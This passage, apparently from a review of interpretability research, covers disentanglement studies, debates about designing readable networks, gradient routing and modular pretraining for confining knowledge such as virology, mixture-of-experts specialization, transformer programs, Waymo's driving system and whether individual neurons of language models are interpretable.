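The researchers used six measures to score how well each network separated the factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. In many cases a lucky run at a bad strength beat an unlucky run at a good one. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the measures don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

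Some of the networks did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. Scores that need no labels, such as how accurately the network rebuilds a picture, were not a clear guide. The researchers also reused the settings that had scored best in one run and compared the resulting network with one picked at random. With a new random start on the same images, the network with the reused settings did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on different images, and to 54.9% when the measure was also different.

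Networks that separated the factors better didn't reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn a further task, though the hope that they would had been one of the main reasons for wanting them. Locatello and colleagues caution that this might change with methods that separate factors more reliably. They didn't test whether people found the networks easier to understand.

### A map drawn by guessing

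John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more optimistic about what structure there is to find but more pessimistic about designing networks for it. Filan interviewed him about his attempts to formalise abstraction in the AXRP episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). In November 2025, Wentworth posted an imaginary dialogue on LessWrong in which two characters propose networks that are interpretable from the start and he explains why they will fail.

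Wentworth starts from the premise that the world has a preferred ontology, a set of categories and parts into which it divides remarkably cleanly. He thinks the same is true of networks trained on the world. This goes beyond what Locatello and colleagues proved but doesn't contradict it, since their theorem is about arbitrary data and Wentworth thinks the real world is special.

Wentworth's next premise is that designers who choose an architecture or a penalty are guessing at this ontology. One character proposes decision trees, then mixtures of them. Wentworth answers that people tried this in the 2000s with random forests, which performed poorly by today's standards and weren't readable. People could often find some structure in them but couldn't see at a glance what the pieces represented. He compares the designer to someone who draws a map of New York without looking at the city, gets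 it wrong, and then adjusts it, still without looking.

The other character proposes sparsity. Wentworth agrees that the world is sparse in some sense but objects that this doesn't justify the details. A designer still has to choose the L1 penalty over other penalties, and decide whether to apply it to activations, weights or clusters of units. Wentworth wants evidence for each of these choices that rules out the alternatives.

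Finally, he argues that when designers guess wrong, the network just looks like a mess, so they learn that the guess was wrong but hardly anything about how to correct it. They can patch the design until the network looks slightly better, but there are too many possible designs to search this way. He concludes that researchers first need a much richer source of evidence about the natural ontology.

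How much designers must know in advance depends on whether a partly correct design is more readable than a completely wrong one. Suppose a design involves 20 yes-or-no choices, which makes 1,048,576 possible designs. If a network is readable only when all 20 are right, a designer who tries the designs one by one needs about half a million attempts on average. If every correct choice makes the network slightly more readable, whatever the other choices are, the designer can start anywhere and find the right design in 21 attempts by changing one choice at a time and keeping the improvements.

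The disentanglement experiment gives some support to Wentworth's pessimism about feedback, because researchers could tell which networks were better only when they had labels. The experiment also poses a problem for his advice, since looking harder at unlabelled data isn't enough unless researchers already assume something about it.

### Can crude guesses add up?

A researcher who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers took Wentworth's dialogue as a veiled attack on the team's paper. Wentworth denied this and said he had drafted the dialogue long before. The researcher agreed that designers might in principle need to guess a lot correctly before making any progress, but argued that the evidence rules out the strongest version of this view.

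The first piece of evidence was the sparse autoencoder, which rests on the crude guess that only a few features should be active at once. The researcher argued that training found features that were imperfect but closer to real concepts than single units were, when it could have produced sparse but meaningless patterns. The second was OpenAI's own work, which also made the connections sparse and found simple circuits for behaviours that had needed a large tangle of autoencoder features. The researcher proposed to keep adding constraints and checking whether each one makes the model nicer or less nice.

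*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about the same work, distinguishes the guess that most features don't interact with most others from the way OpenAI imposed it. Setting weights to zero is a straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions, but some sparse autoencoders aim for them too. According to the post, the researchers accepted the downside of training a new model from scratch because it gives clean circuits. The distinction partly answers Wentworth's demand for evidence about every detail, since people can use zero weights for convenience without believing that the world is built that way.

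Both steps are less secure than this account suggests. Arora and colleagues found that a model's ordinary units can be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so the first guess may have added little. A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suspects, but hasn't checked, that misleading pruning has also affected recent work on ordinary units, so that finding may be flawed too. In the second step, pruning can produce a small circuit even for a nonsense rule that the model never learned, so a designer who judges constraints by whether circuits shrink could be improving the wrong thing. Predictions about the full model, like the one about long lists, give better feedback but take much longer to get, because someone has to understand a circuit before predicting anything from it.

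### How hard to push

Another commenter on the dialogue thought designers face a trade-off in how strongly they impose a guess. On this view, deep learning works because training is free to find its own internal categories, but people may not recognise those categories. A gentle push towards sparsity, for example, leaves the network about as messy as before, while a hard push badly impairs learning. The commenter pointed to the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase in compute that OpenAI's sparse models need. A strength in between may be useful, but designers would have to find it by trial and error.

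The OpenAI researcher thought those figures were pessimistic, because the team had focused on making the method work and put little effort into making it efficient. The researcher didn't expect the method to ever match ordinary training, but thought a readable model about one GPT generation behind the best would still be very valuable for a theory of intelligence.

The commenter also thought the trade-off could be avoided. A constraint hurts performance only if it interferes with the structure training would otherwise find. If designers discovered part of the true ontology and built it in, training would have fewer wrong solutions to search through, and the network could become both more capable and easier to understand.

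A small calculation shows how close to the truth such a constraint has to be. Suppose a network has to learn two weights from noisy data, and each estimate is typically off by 1, independently of the other. The expected squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2. A designer who believes the two weights are equal can force both to take the average of the estimates. This halves the error from noise, but if the true weights differ by d, each is also off by d/2:

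total error = 1 + d²/2

The constraint helps when this is below 2, or when d is less than about 1.4, so an approximately correct guess is good enough when data are scarce. With 100 times as much data, each estimate is off by only 0.1, and the constraint helps only if d is less than about 0.14. A guess that helps at first can therefore hurt once there is more data, much as Sutton described for built-in knowledge.

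A constraint that is exactly right doesn't have this problem, but it can improve performance without making a network easier to understand. Convolution made image networks far easier to train, but people still had to interpret the filters. The commenter similarly worried that developers would eagerly adopt constraints that improve performance, and that for a while models might become more capable faster than people learned to understand them. In the most optimistic case, the commenter thought, a readable version of GPT-3 or GPT-4 would make it obvious how to train much better models by hand-coding some of their high-level structure. The commenter considered a clean split into a world model, a planner and a goal almost certainly too much to hope for, but thought something roughly in that direction might be possible. The OpenAI researcher doubted that even a full understanding of such a model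 would make training much more efficient, because that probably requires a different level of understanding from knowing how a model generalises. The researcher thought ordinary research on performance would achieve more for the same effort.

### A symmetry in DNA

A practitioner in the same discussion had spent several months building an interpretable DNA language model and used one exact fact about DNA in its design. DNA's two strands run in opposite directions, with A always opposite T and C opposite G, so AACG on one strand reads CGTT on the other. The practitioner designed the network so that switching strands changes its activations in a fixed, matching way, and reported that models with this symmetry trained far more quickly than unconstrained ones. The report is a single forum comment without figures, but it is consistent with the argument for correct constraints.

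The effect on readability was less clear. Unconstrained models learned many features that stayed the same on either strand, while the constrained models never appeared to learn any. The practitioner could often interpret units after training but couldn't have predicted them. The practitioner had hoped to find one unit for each of two known 22-letter patterns, CRP and FNR, but found a group of units that each responded to a single position in those patterns.

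The most useful tool was an image showing how similar the activations are at every pair of positions in a sequence. *weird features in protein llms*, apparently by the same person, applies this to a protein model called ESM-C. Along an alpha helix, a common spiral segment of a protein, the image shows diagonal stripes that repeat every seven amino acids. Someone using only a sparse autoencoder would have to find every relevant feature to see the whole pattern. The post also warns that some stripes may come from the input. A protein made of two identical halves would produce a stripe even if the model had learned nothing and assigned a random code to each short stretch of amino acids.

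The practitioner concluded, like Wentworth, that people need ways to look at a network's structure without presuming what it is, but knew of no tool that would reveal the strand symmetry in an unconstrained model to someone who wasn't already looking for it. In this case, knowledge of the symmetry came from biology.

### Do logic and probability make a model readable?

Some researchers would rather replace neural networks with logic or probability models, whose structure people already understand. Wentworth argued against this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a well-known diagram, called a Bayesian network or Bayes net, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The names make the diagram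 seem easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same model could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing every name with a random string wouldn't change how the software behaves.

Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the quantities inside a model to things in the world, and he thinks people are no better at this for a node labelled "tree" than for a unit in a neural network. He even suggests it's lucky that deep learning is winning, because nobody mistakes an unlabelled unit for one they understand. The results on concept bottlenecks support his distrust of labels, since a unit labelled as a single clinical sign in a knee X-ray could carry a general estimate of how bad the knee was.

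His opponents answered that structure is useful even without names. If each of the five quantities in the sprinkler diagram has two possible values, a full table of their joint probabilities needs 31 numbers, while the diagram needs only 11. The arrows also help to match lost names to their nodes, but only for someone who still has the list of names and knows how seasons, rain, sprinklers and pavements affect each other. That person can rule out all but two of the 120 ways to assign the five names to the five nodes, and those two differ only in swapping rain and sprinkler.

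One commenter pointed out that people also know which procedure a Bayes net uses to draw conclusions. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running that procedure on a large Bayes net, it would be major progress, even if they couldn't yet tell what the nodes represented. Anyone who uses a Bayes net directly already has that knowledge. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it.

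A later reviewer agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts people have to interpret also matters. A probability model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but people can't read either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another commenter replied that they expected flexible probability models to need about as many parameters as neural networks, and far fewer only where people understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or where the data are too noisy to support anything more complex. Rudin also expects simple models to do well on such noisy data.

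A researcher in probabilistic programming, which expresses probability models as computer programs, was more hopeful. The researcher cited the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software as large models that people can understand, though no one person understands all of either, and suggested that language models could propose names for the variables in learned programs. But people wrote those examples by hand. The reviewer doubted that the approach would scale to a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated than today's small examples, and asked how software would name the intuitions of a leading physicist thinking about mathematics. Wentworth added that even in large handwritten programs, variables stop matching their names, and that many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind.

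*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* takes the other side of this dispute and suggests that the huge tables of numbers in neural networks may be the best option available. A commenter replied that an architecture with the same abilities and fewer unlabelled parts would still be an improvement. The commenter also preferred an AI that keeps its predictions about the world in one component and its estimates of what is desirable in another, even if people can't read either one.

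## Can people fix the layout and let training fill it in?

Designers who can't predict a network's internal categories can still decide where some of its knowledge should go. For example, to keep knowledge about viruses in one part of a network, they have to recognise texts about viruses, but they don't have to know how the network will represent a virus.

### Choosing which weights an example may change

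In ordinary training, each example adjusts every weight that affected the answer. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) lets people choose which parts of the network learn from which data. It multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example, usually 1 where learning may happen and 0 where it may not. The whole network still computes the answer.

Suppose a network adds two numbers, a from its first block and b from its second, and people have reserved the second block for virology. On a text about viruses the correct sum is 1, so the loss is

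(a + b − 1)²

Both numbers start at 0, where the slope is 2(0 + 0 − 1) = −2 for each. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training raises both to 0.2 in one step, and over many steps each approaches 0.5. With a mask of 0 for the first block and 1 for the second, only the second block's number, b, changes. It rises to 0.2 in one step and eventually approaches 1. Deleting the second block after training leaves the ordinary network with an output of about 0.5 and the masked network with an output of 0.

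Developers could get the same result by deleting every virology text from the training data. Routing is more useful when people have failed to label some of those texts. Suppose labelled texts have raised b to 0.9, and the network then trains on unlabelled virology texts without a mask. The sum is only 0.1 too low, so the first step raises a by 0.02 instead of 0.2, and a never gets past 0.05. The reserved block already supplies most of the sum, so the other block has little left to learn, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

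Their first test used a small network that compresses a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and added an L1 penalty on all 32. A separate decoder that received only the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Such a split doesn't happen by default, since a network trained on only half of the digits still produced 32 numbers good enough to redraw the others.

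One experiment routed the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream of a language model with 303 million parameters. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which had not been routed. Increasing the number made the model write about California. This absorption of related words helps here, but it also means that "California" is too narrow a label for what the number represents.

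A larger test used 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "influenza", and a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed these words to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those units. They trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair the damage. Finally, they tried to restore the model's knowledge of virology by training it on two virology examples.

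| Text | Loss before deletion | After deletion | After both kinds of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone raised the loss on general text more than on virology, so the rest of the model evidently depended on those units too. The separation appeared only after retraining, when the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 routed words from the measurement hardly changed this result.

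Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to an agent's behaviour. In a simple grid game, they wanted the agent to walk to a diamond and not to a ghost, but the reward distinguished the two only in labelled episodes, which the agent could recognise. An agent trained on rewards alone learned to avoid the ghost in those episodes and to walk to nearby ghosts in the rest. They then gave the agent two expert subnetworks, one for each object, and let each labelled episode train only the expert for the object the agent had reached. With 5% of episodes labelled, the diamond expert did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels.

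### Missing labels and bigger models

The original masks block the gradient at a unit's activation. This also changes the gradient that reaches earlier layers, and it still lets the routed text update some weights outside the reserved region. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) corrects both faults with selective gradient masking, which computes the full gradient and then sets it to zero for the weights that an example may not change. The method switches off the reserved weights on text confidently labelled as harmless, so that the network learns to work without them, and lets unlabelled text update all the weights.

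In one experiment, researchers tried to confine Spanish to a small part of a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer for Spanish. To measure how much Spanish the rest of the network had learned, they removed the reserved parts and compared the model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the total, were unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This figure stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

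Two sciences are probably harder to separate than two languages, so the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small region of the model for biology. The labels were imperfect because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. At any given loss on other subjects, the model did worse on biology than one trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. It needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same performance on general subjects.

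The model was also slow to relearn biology. It needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with an ordinary model, the same number as the more strictly filtered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then had it suppressed after training needed only 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, gives each feed-forward layer a large core and several small modules. In the main experiment, the modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. A virology text passes through the core and the virology module. It always trains the module but trains the core only half the time. Developers can later switch on any combination of modules, for example turning on the virology module only for users they trust.

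Roland and colleagues score each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. On children's stories, GRAM scored 0.94 on ordinary topics and 0.95 on special topics with their modules on. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.96 on both. On one special topic with its module off, GRAM scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering.

A score of 0.61 may seem high for a subject that has been removed, and the difference in loss is even smaller. If loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), as Filan estimates, stopping at 60% of the compute leaves the loss only about 2.6% higher. Much of what helps a model predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, and removing it would damage everything else. Roland and colleagues found that the gap on removed subjects widened as models grew, and they suspect that larger models learn more that is specific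 to each subject.

In a model with 800 million parameters and half of the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85. A third method trains a core first and then adds a small adapter for each subject. It matched GRAM when all labels were present and scored 0.85 when half were missing. It got worse when several adapters were on at once.

GRAM needs one training run, whereas filtering needed five, and it uses at most 10% more active feed-forward parameters. The researchers ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and at 5 billion parameters the model did unexpectedly well on virology, which they attribute to their settings. Anthropic hasn't applied GRAM to any Claude models or tested it at the scale of the most capable ones. The company warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

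After such training, people know which module to examine for a subject, and they can test this by switching the module off. In GRAM, doing so raises the loss mostly on a small set of specialised words, as it should. This is a better guarantee of what a module does than its name, since modules named "find" and "count" often did something else. But the method doesn't restrict what happens inside a module, and the core also learned from virology texts. Anyone who wants to know how the network reasons about a virus still has to interpret both the module and the core.

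### Experts with and without assigned jobs

A mixture-of-experts model already consists of separate parts, and people can assign each expert a subject. DEMix, a design by Gururangan and colleagues, gives each subject one expert per layer and uses only that expert for texts on the subject. It works poorly when some subjects have much more text than others, as Roland and colleagues point out, because without a shared core every expert has to learn basic English from its own texts.

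DEMix also loses the benefit of absorption. Cloud and colleagues compared it with gradient routing on stories about forests. DEMix sent any unlabelled stories to the general expert alone, so the forest expert couldn't reduce what the general expert had to learn from them. As a result, deleting the forest expert made the model worse at forest stories only when all of them had been labelled.

Most large models leave the assignment to a router. For each token it computes a score for every expert, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses only the top few. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the router keeps two experts, the layer's output is

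0.67 × (first expert's output) + 0.24 × (second expert's output)

Developers also add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly, because otherwise the router tends to send them all to a few experts. In their survey, Gao and colleagues count this design as interpretable because the router's choices show which experts handled an input, though that record is useful only if people can say what each expert does.

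One hope is that using many experts will make each one specific enough to name. In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), one expert in a 32-expert image classifier handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. As the number of experts rose to 1,024, each came closer to handling a single kind of image. Monet (Park and colleagues, 2025), short for a mixture of monosemantic experts, is a language-model design with a similar aim. People don't assign its experts' meanings in advance.

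The evidence on standard language models is mixed. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) recounts that early studies of multilingual models reported experts that served particular languages. In later general-purpose models, however, routing matched human subject areas only weakly. Specialization by language also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English and found that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model favoured one of the two languages, while about a quarter did in a Nemotron model.

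Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are the most optimistic. They asked a language model to describe an expert's job from the 20 passages in which that expert had its largest effect. A second model used the description to tell passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1. The jobs were narrow, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or continuing chemical names ending in "-amine" or "-ium".

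They also found that single units inside experts matched concepts better than units in ordinary models did. This comparison somewhat favours experts, because the researchers searched every expert in every layer for the best match and tested it only on tokens the router had already sent to that expert.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, partly by studying the same model, OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 groups on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared with one group if each expert had a single subject and about 16.6 if the features were picked at random.

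Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert handles several subjects. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering, just as rare features can share a unit. The penalty for uneven use also makes single-subject experts less likely. If a batch of training text is mostly about medicine, the router can spread it evenly only by sending medical tokens to many experts. Descriptions that list several features predicted the router's choices in gpt-oss-20b with a score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens an expert receives. People can therefore describe experts better if they don't assign each one a single job, although a score of 0.49 leaves much unexplained.

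The two studies measured different things, which may explain most of their disagreement. Herbst and colleagues based their descriptions on the passages where an expert had the most influence, while Lasy and colleagues examined what causes an expert to be chosen at all. Anthropic's researchers had earlier faced the same difficulty when they judged single units by their strongest activations.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the units inside the experts of six models. For each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they picked the 6.25% of units that contributed most in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these units, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The units for one subject were spread unevenly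 over experts that also served other subjects. On average, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the units picked for only one subject.

On this account, subjects do have their own machinery, but its boundaries don't match the designers' divisions between experts. Designers who fix the number and size of the experts have no particular reason to expect them to correspond to subjects such as medicine or law. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and says that routing should be expected to match human categories only if training includes an explicit objective for it. Labels provide such an objective in GRAM and DEMix, but only for the subjects that somebody labelled.

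### Training a network that converts into code

People can also fix the kinds of step a network may take and let training combine them. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman et al., 2023) trains a restricted transformer on examples, then converts it into a program that people can read. The Tracr compiler, built at Google DeepMind (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023), instead starts from a program that a person has written.

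A Transformer Program gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes all its information together there. Two variables that can each take ten values occupy 20 numbers in total, exactly two of which are 1 while the rest are 0. Each part of the network reads particular variables and writes its result to a new one, so people can trace where every value came from.

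Suppose a network reads "a 3 b 7 a" and has to answer 3, because 3 followed the earlier "a". A two-step program can do this. First, every position copies the token just before it into a new variable, which a person might call `previous`.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | a | 3 | b | 7 | a |
| `previous` | – | a | 3 | b | 7 |

The last position then looks for a place where `previous` equals its own `token`. It finds position 2 and copies the token there, which is 3.

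When a program is learned instead of written by hand, training has to learn which variables each attention head should compare and which one it should copy. These choices are discrete, so they have no gradient. A count of nonzero weights has the same problem, and the solution here resembles the random switches used for that count. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), the method trains a probability distribution over the possible discrete networks. After training, the software picks one option for each choice and writes out the code.

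The converted network computes exactly what the program does, so the program can't be an unfaithful explanation of it, as a decision tree fitted to a network can be. Friedman and colleagues found effective programs for several artificial and real-world tasks, and could look for errors in them with ordinary debugging software. They also acknowledged that the discrete choices make training considerably harder, and that the learned programs can still be complicated and unintuitive, especially for more difficult tasks. Training doesn't give variables helpful names like `previous`, so a person has to work out what each new variable is for, as with the nodes of an unlabelled Bayes net.

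Later researchers have kept the approach and worked on its weaknesses. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) is meant to narrow the gap between performance and interpretability, so the restrictions evidently reduced performance. *Weights to Code* (2026) introduces a Discrete Transformer from which software can extract readable algorithms for people to verify. The approach suits tasks that have a short exact procedure, such as counting brackets.

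### Readable outputs in a driving system

Engineers have tried both extremes of this choice in self-driving cars. Early systems consisted of many specialised modules, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to notice when a light turned green. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of AI at Tesla, said his team had used an explicit, modular design because it was much easier to debug, but found it very hard to write human values as code. Tesla then replaced that code with an end-to-end network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

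Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design for its driverless taxis. One component combines data from cameras, laser scanners and radar. Another, built on Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Both pass their results to a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The components communicate through embeddings, long lists of learned numbers whose meaning nobody specifies, and the training signal can flow back through all three components.

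The model also produces a compact description of the scene that people can read, listing objects, their attributes and the elements of the road. Waymo uses it to check the car's decisions, to run realistic simulations efficiently, and to give the system feedback during training. Engineers fixed the form of this description, and training determines how the network fills it in from sensor data.

The description doesn't necessarily explain why the car chose a path. The embeddings passed alongside it could carry information it leaves out, like the side channel next to a concept bottleneck. If the car slows down for something that is represented in the embeddings but missing from the description, an engineer who reads the description won't find the reason. Neither of Waymo's two posts about the design reports how much the path depends on the description, or how much accuracy is lost by producing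 it.

Waymo therefore doesn't rely on the description as an explanation. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and stops the car from following one that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Rejecting a path that runs into a cyclist requires the positions of the cyclist and the path, but not the network's reasons for proposing it, so readable outputs are useful even if the reasoning behind them stays opaque. The check is weakest when the sensors or the network miss an object altogether. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also says that the component that proposes paths supplies signals for checking them, so some errors could affect both the proposal and the check.

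Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company has moved to fewer, larger models because its many small modules became impossible to maintain and built in "brittle human priors". This is close to Sutton's account of other fields. But Waymo does not use a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation.

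Waymo hasn't published the tests behind that statement, and it has a commercial interest in making it, since newer rivals are pursuing end-to-end systems. Still, when Waymo, which runs a large fleet, gave up most of its hand-built modules, it kept a fixed format for describing the road and a separate check on the result. It left nearly everything between them to training.

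## Can structure be learned first and fixed by hand afterwards?

Waymo's engineers specified the format of their scene description before training filled it in. In 2020, Shah suggested the opposite order, in which developers would train a moderately capable system end to end, find out what its modules do, and use those modules in training a more capable one.

If the structure is learned first, nobody has to guess a good one in advance, as Wentworth accuses designers of doing, because a trained network already contains one that works. The extra training run could also take little compute. Under the scaling laws that Filan used, training compute grows as N^1.6, so a model with a tenth of the parameters needs 1/10^1.6, or about 2.5%, as much. Most of the work would be interpreting the trained network.

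Shah described this approach in a single sentence. To carry it out, developers would have to read the first network, extract its useful parts in a form they can work with, build those parts into the next network, and keep further training from changing what the parts mean.

### Are ordinary networks readable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, October 2026) reported very different results from those of 2023, when reading a language model unit by unit looked hopeless. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the units of a small model from 0 to 14, and the median unit got 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

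He now works at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, so a unit whose positive and negative values mean different things counts as two.

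Some of a unit's functions seem unrelated until they are examined more closely. One unit responds to the Titanic, and its other activations looked like a separate function until Cammarata noticed that the word "boat" often followed them. The software had evaluated each activation using only the text before it. Other units gain related functions during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished unit may mistake these functions for an arbitrary mixture.

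He also revisits the evidence that had turned researchers away from single units. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a famous unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, he and a colleague found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog units, and they thought later units could recover the car feature from that combination. He now reports that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

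Cammarata retrained the classifier with newer architectural components, keeping the model size and training data the same, and the share of easily interpretable units in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Engineers had introduced these components to help deep layers learn, and nobody had chosen them for interpretability. Smaller versions of the network didn't mix unrelated things in one unit either. They had one unit for cars in general, while larger versions had units for particular kinds of car.

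The 90% figure is uncertain. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how many weak activations people count and what they accept as a single concept. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found that a unit's strongest activations can share a meaning that the weaker ones lack, so it matters whether the weaker ones have any effect.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the expert units' activations to zero each time they ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The loss rose by only 2.9%, so describing only the strong activations covers most of what this model uses.

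AI agents then wrote a description of each unit by experimenting on it. A second model that saw only the description could tell passages where the unit fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since "passages about Colorado" would do well even if the unit responded only to Colorado's mountains. Two further tests are harder to pass with a vague description. The second model used the descriptions to predict activations token by token, and replacing the real values with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the unit. The second model could also write text that activated units more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units have several unrelated functions. One unit for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second use for tornadoes.

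### Reading a unit by what it adds

A unit in a feed-forward layer can add only one thing to the residual stream, apart from strength and sign:

contribution = activation × output vector

A unit's output vector is a list of weights that doesn't depend on the text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore looked at what units contribute as well as what activates them. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the unit activates doesn't mention John, and someone who read only the inputs would conclude that it mixes computer security with the Bible.

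In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts are more spread out. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, though those units generally represent concepts related to the fact.

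The 1% and the 90% measure different things. A unit that fires for two unrelated reasons but always adds "John" easily passes the output test, yet a person who wants to predict when it will fire still has to learn both reasons.

### How many units does one prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many units each model had to keep. The table gives the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

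| Family | Parameters | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their units for each token. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of units grows 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rises about 20-fold.

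The group also questioned the original figure of 92.2%, which leaves out a shared expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active units, rather than the 8% or so implied by the original figure. In two other mixture-of-experts models, units looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the units look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hadn't yet checked this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

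A total of 286,000 descriptions is too many to read to explain one word, but that is how many it takes to preserve everything the model predicts. A single behaviour can need far less. In 2025, researchers found that about 100 ordinary units were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

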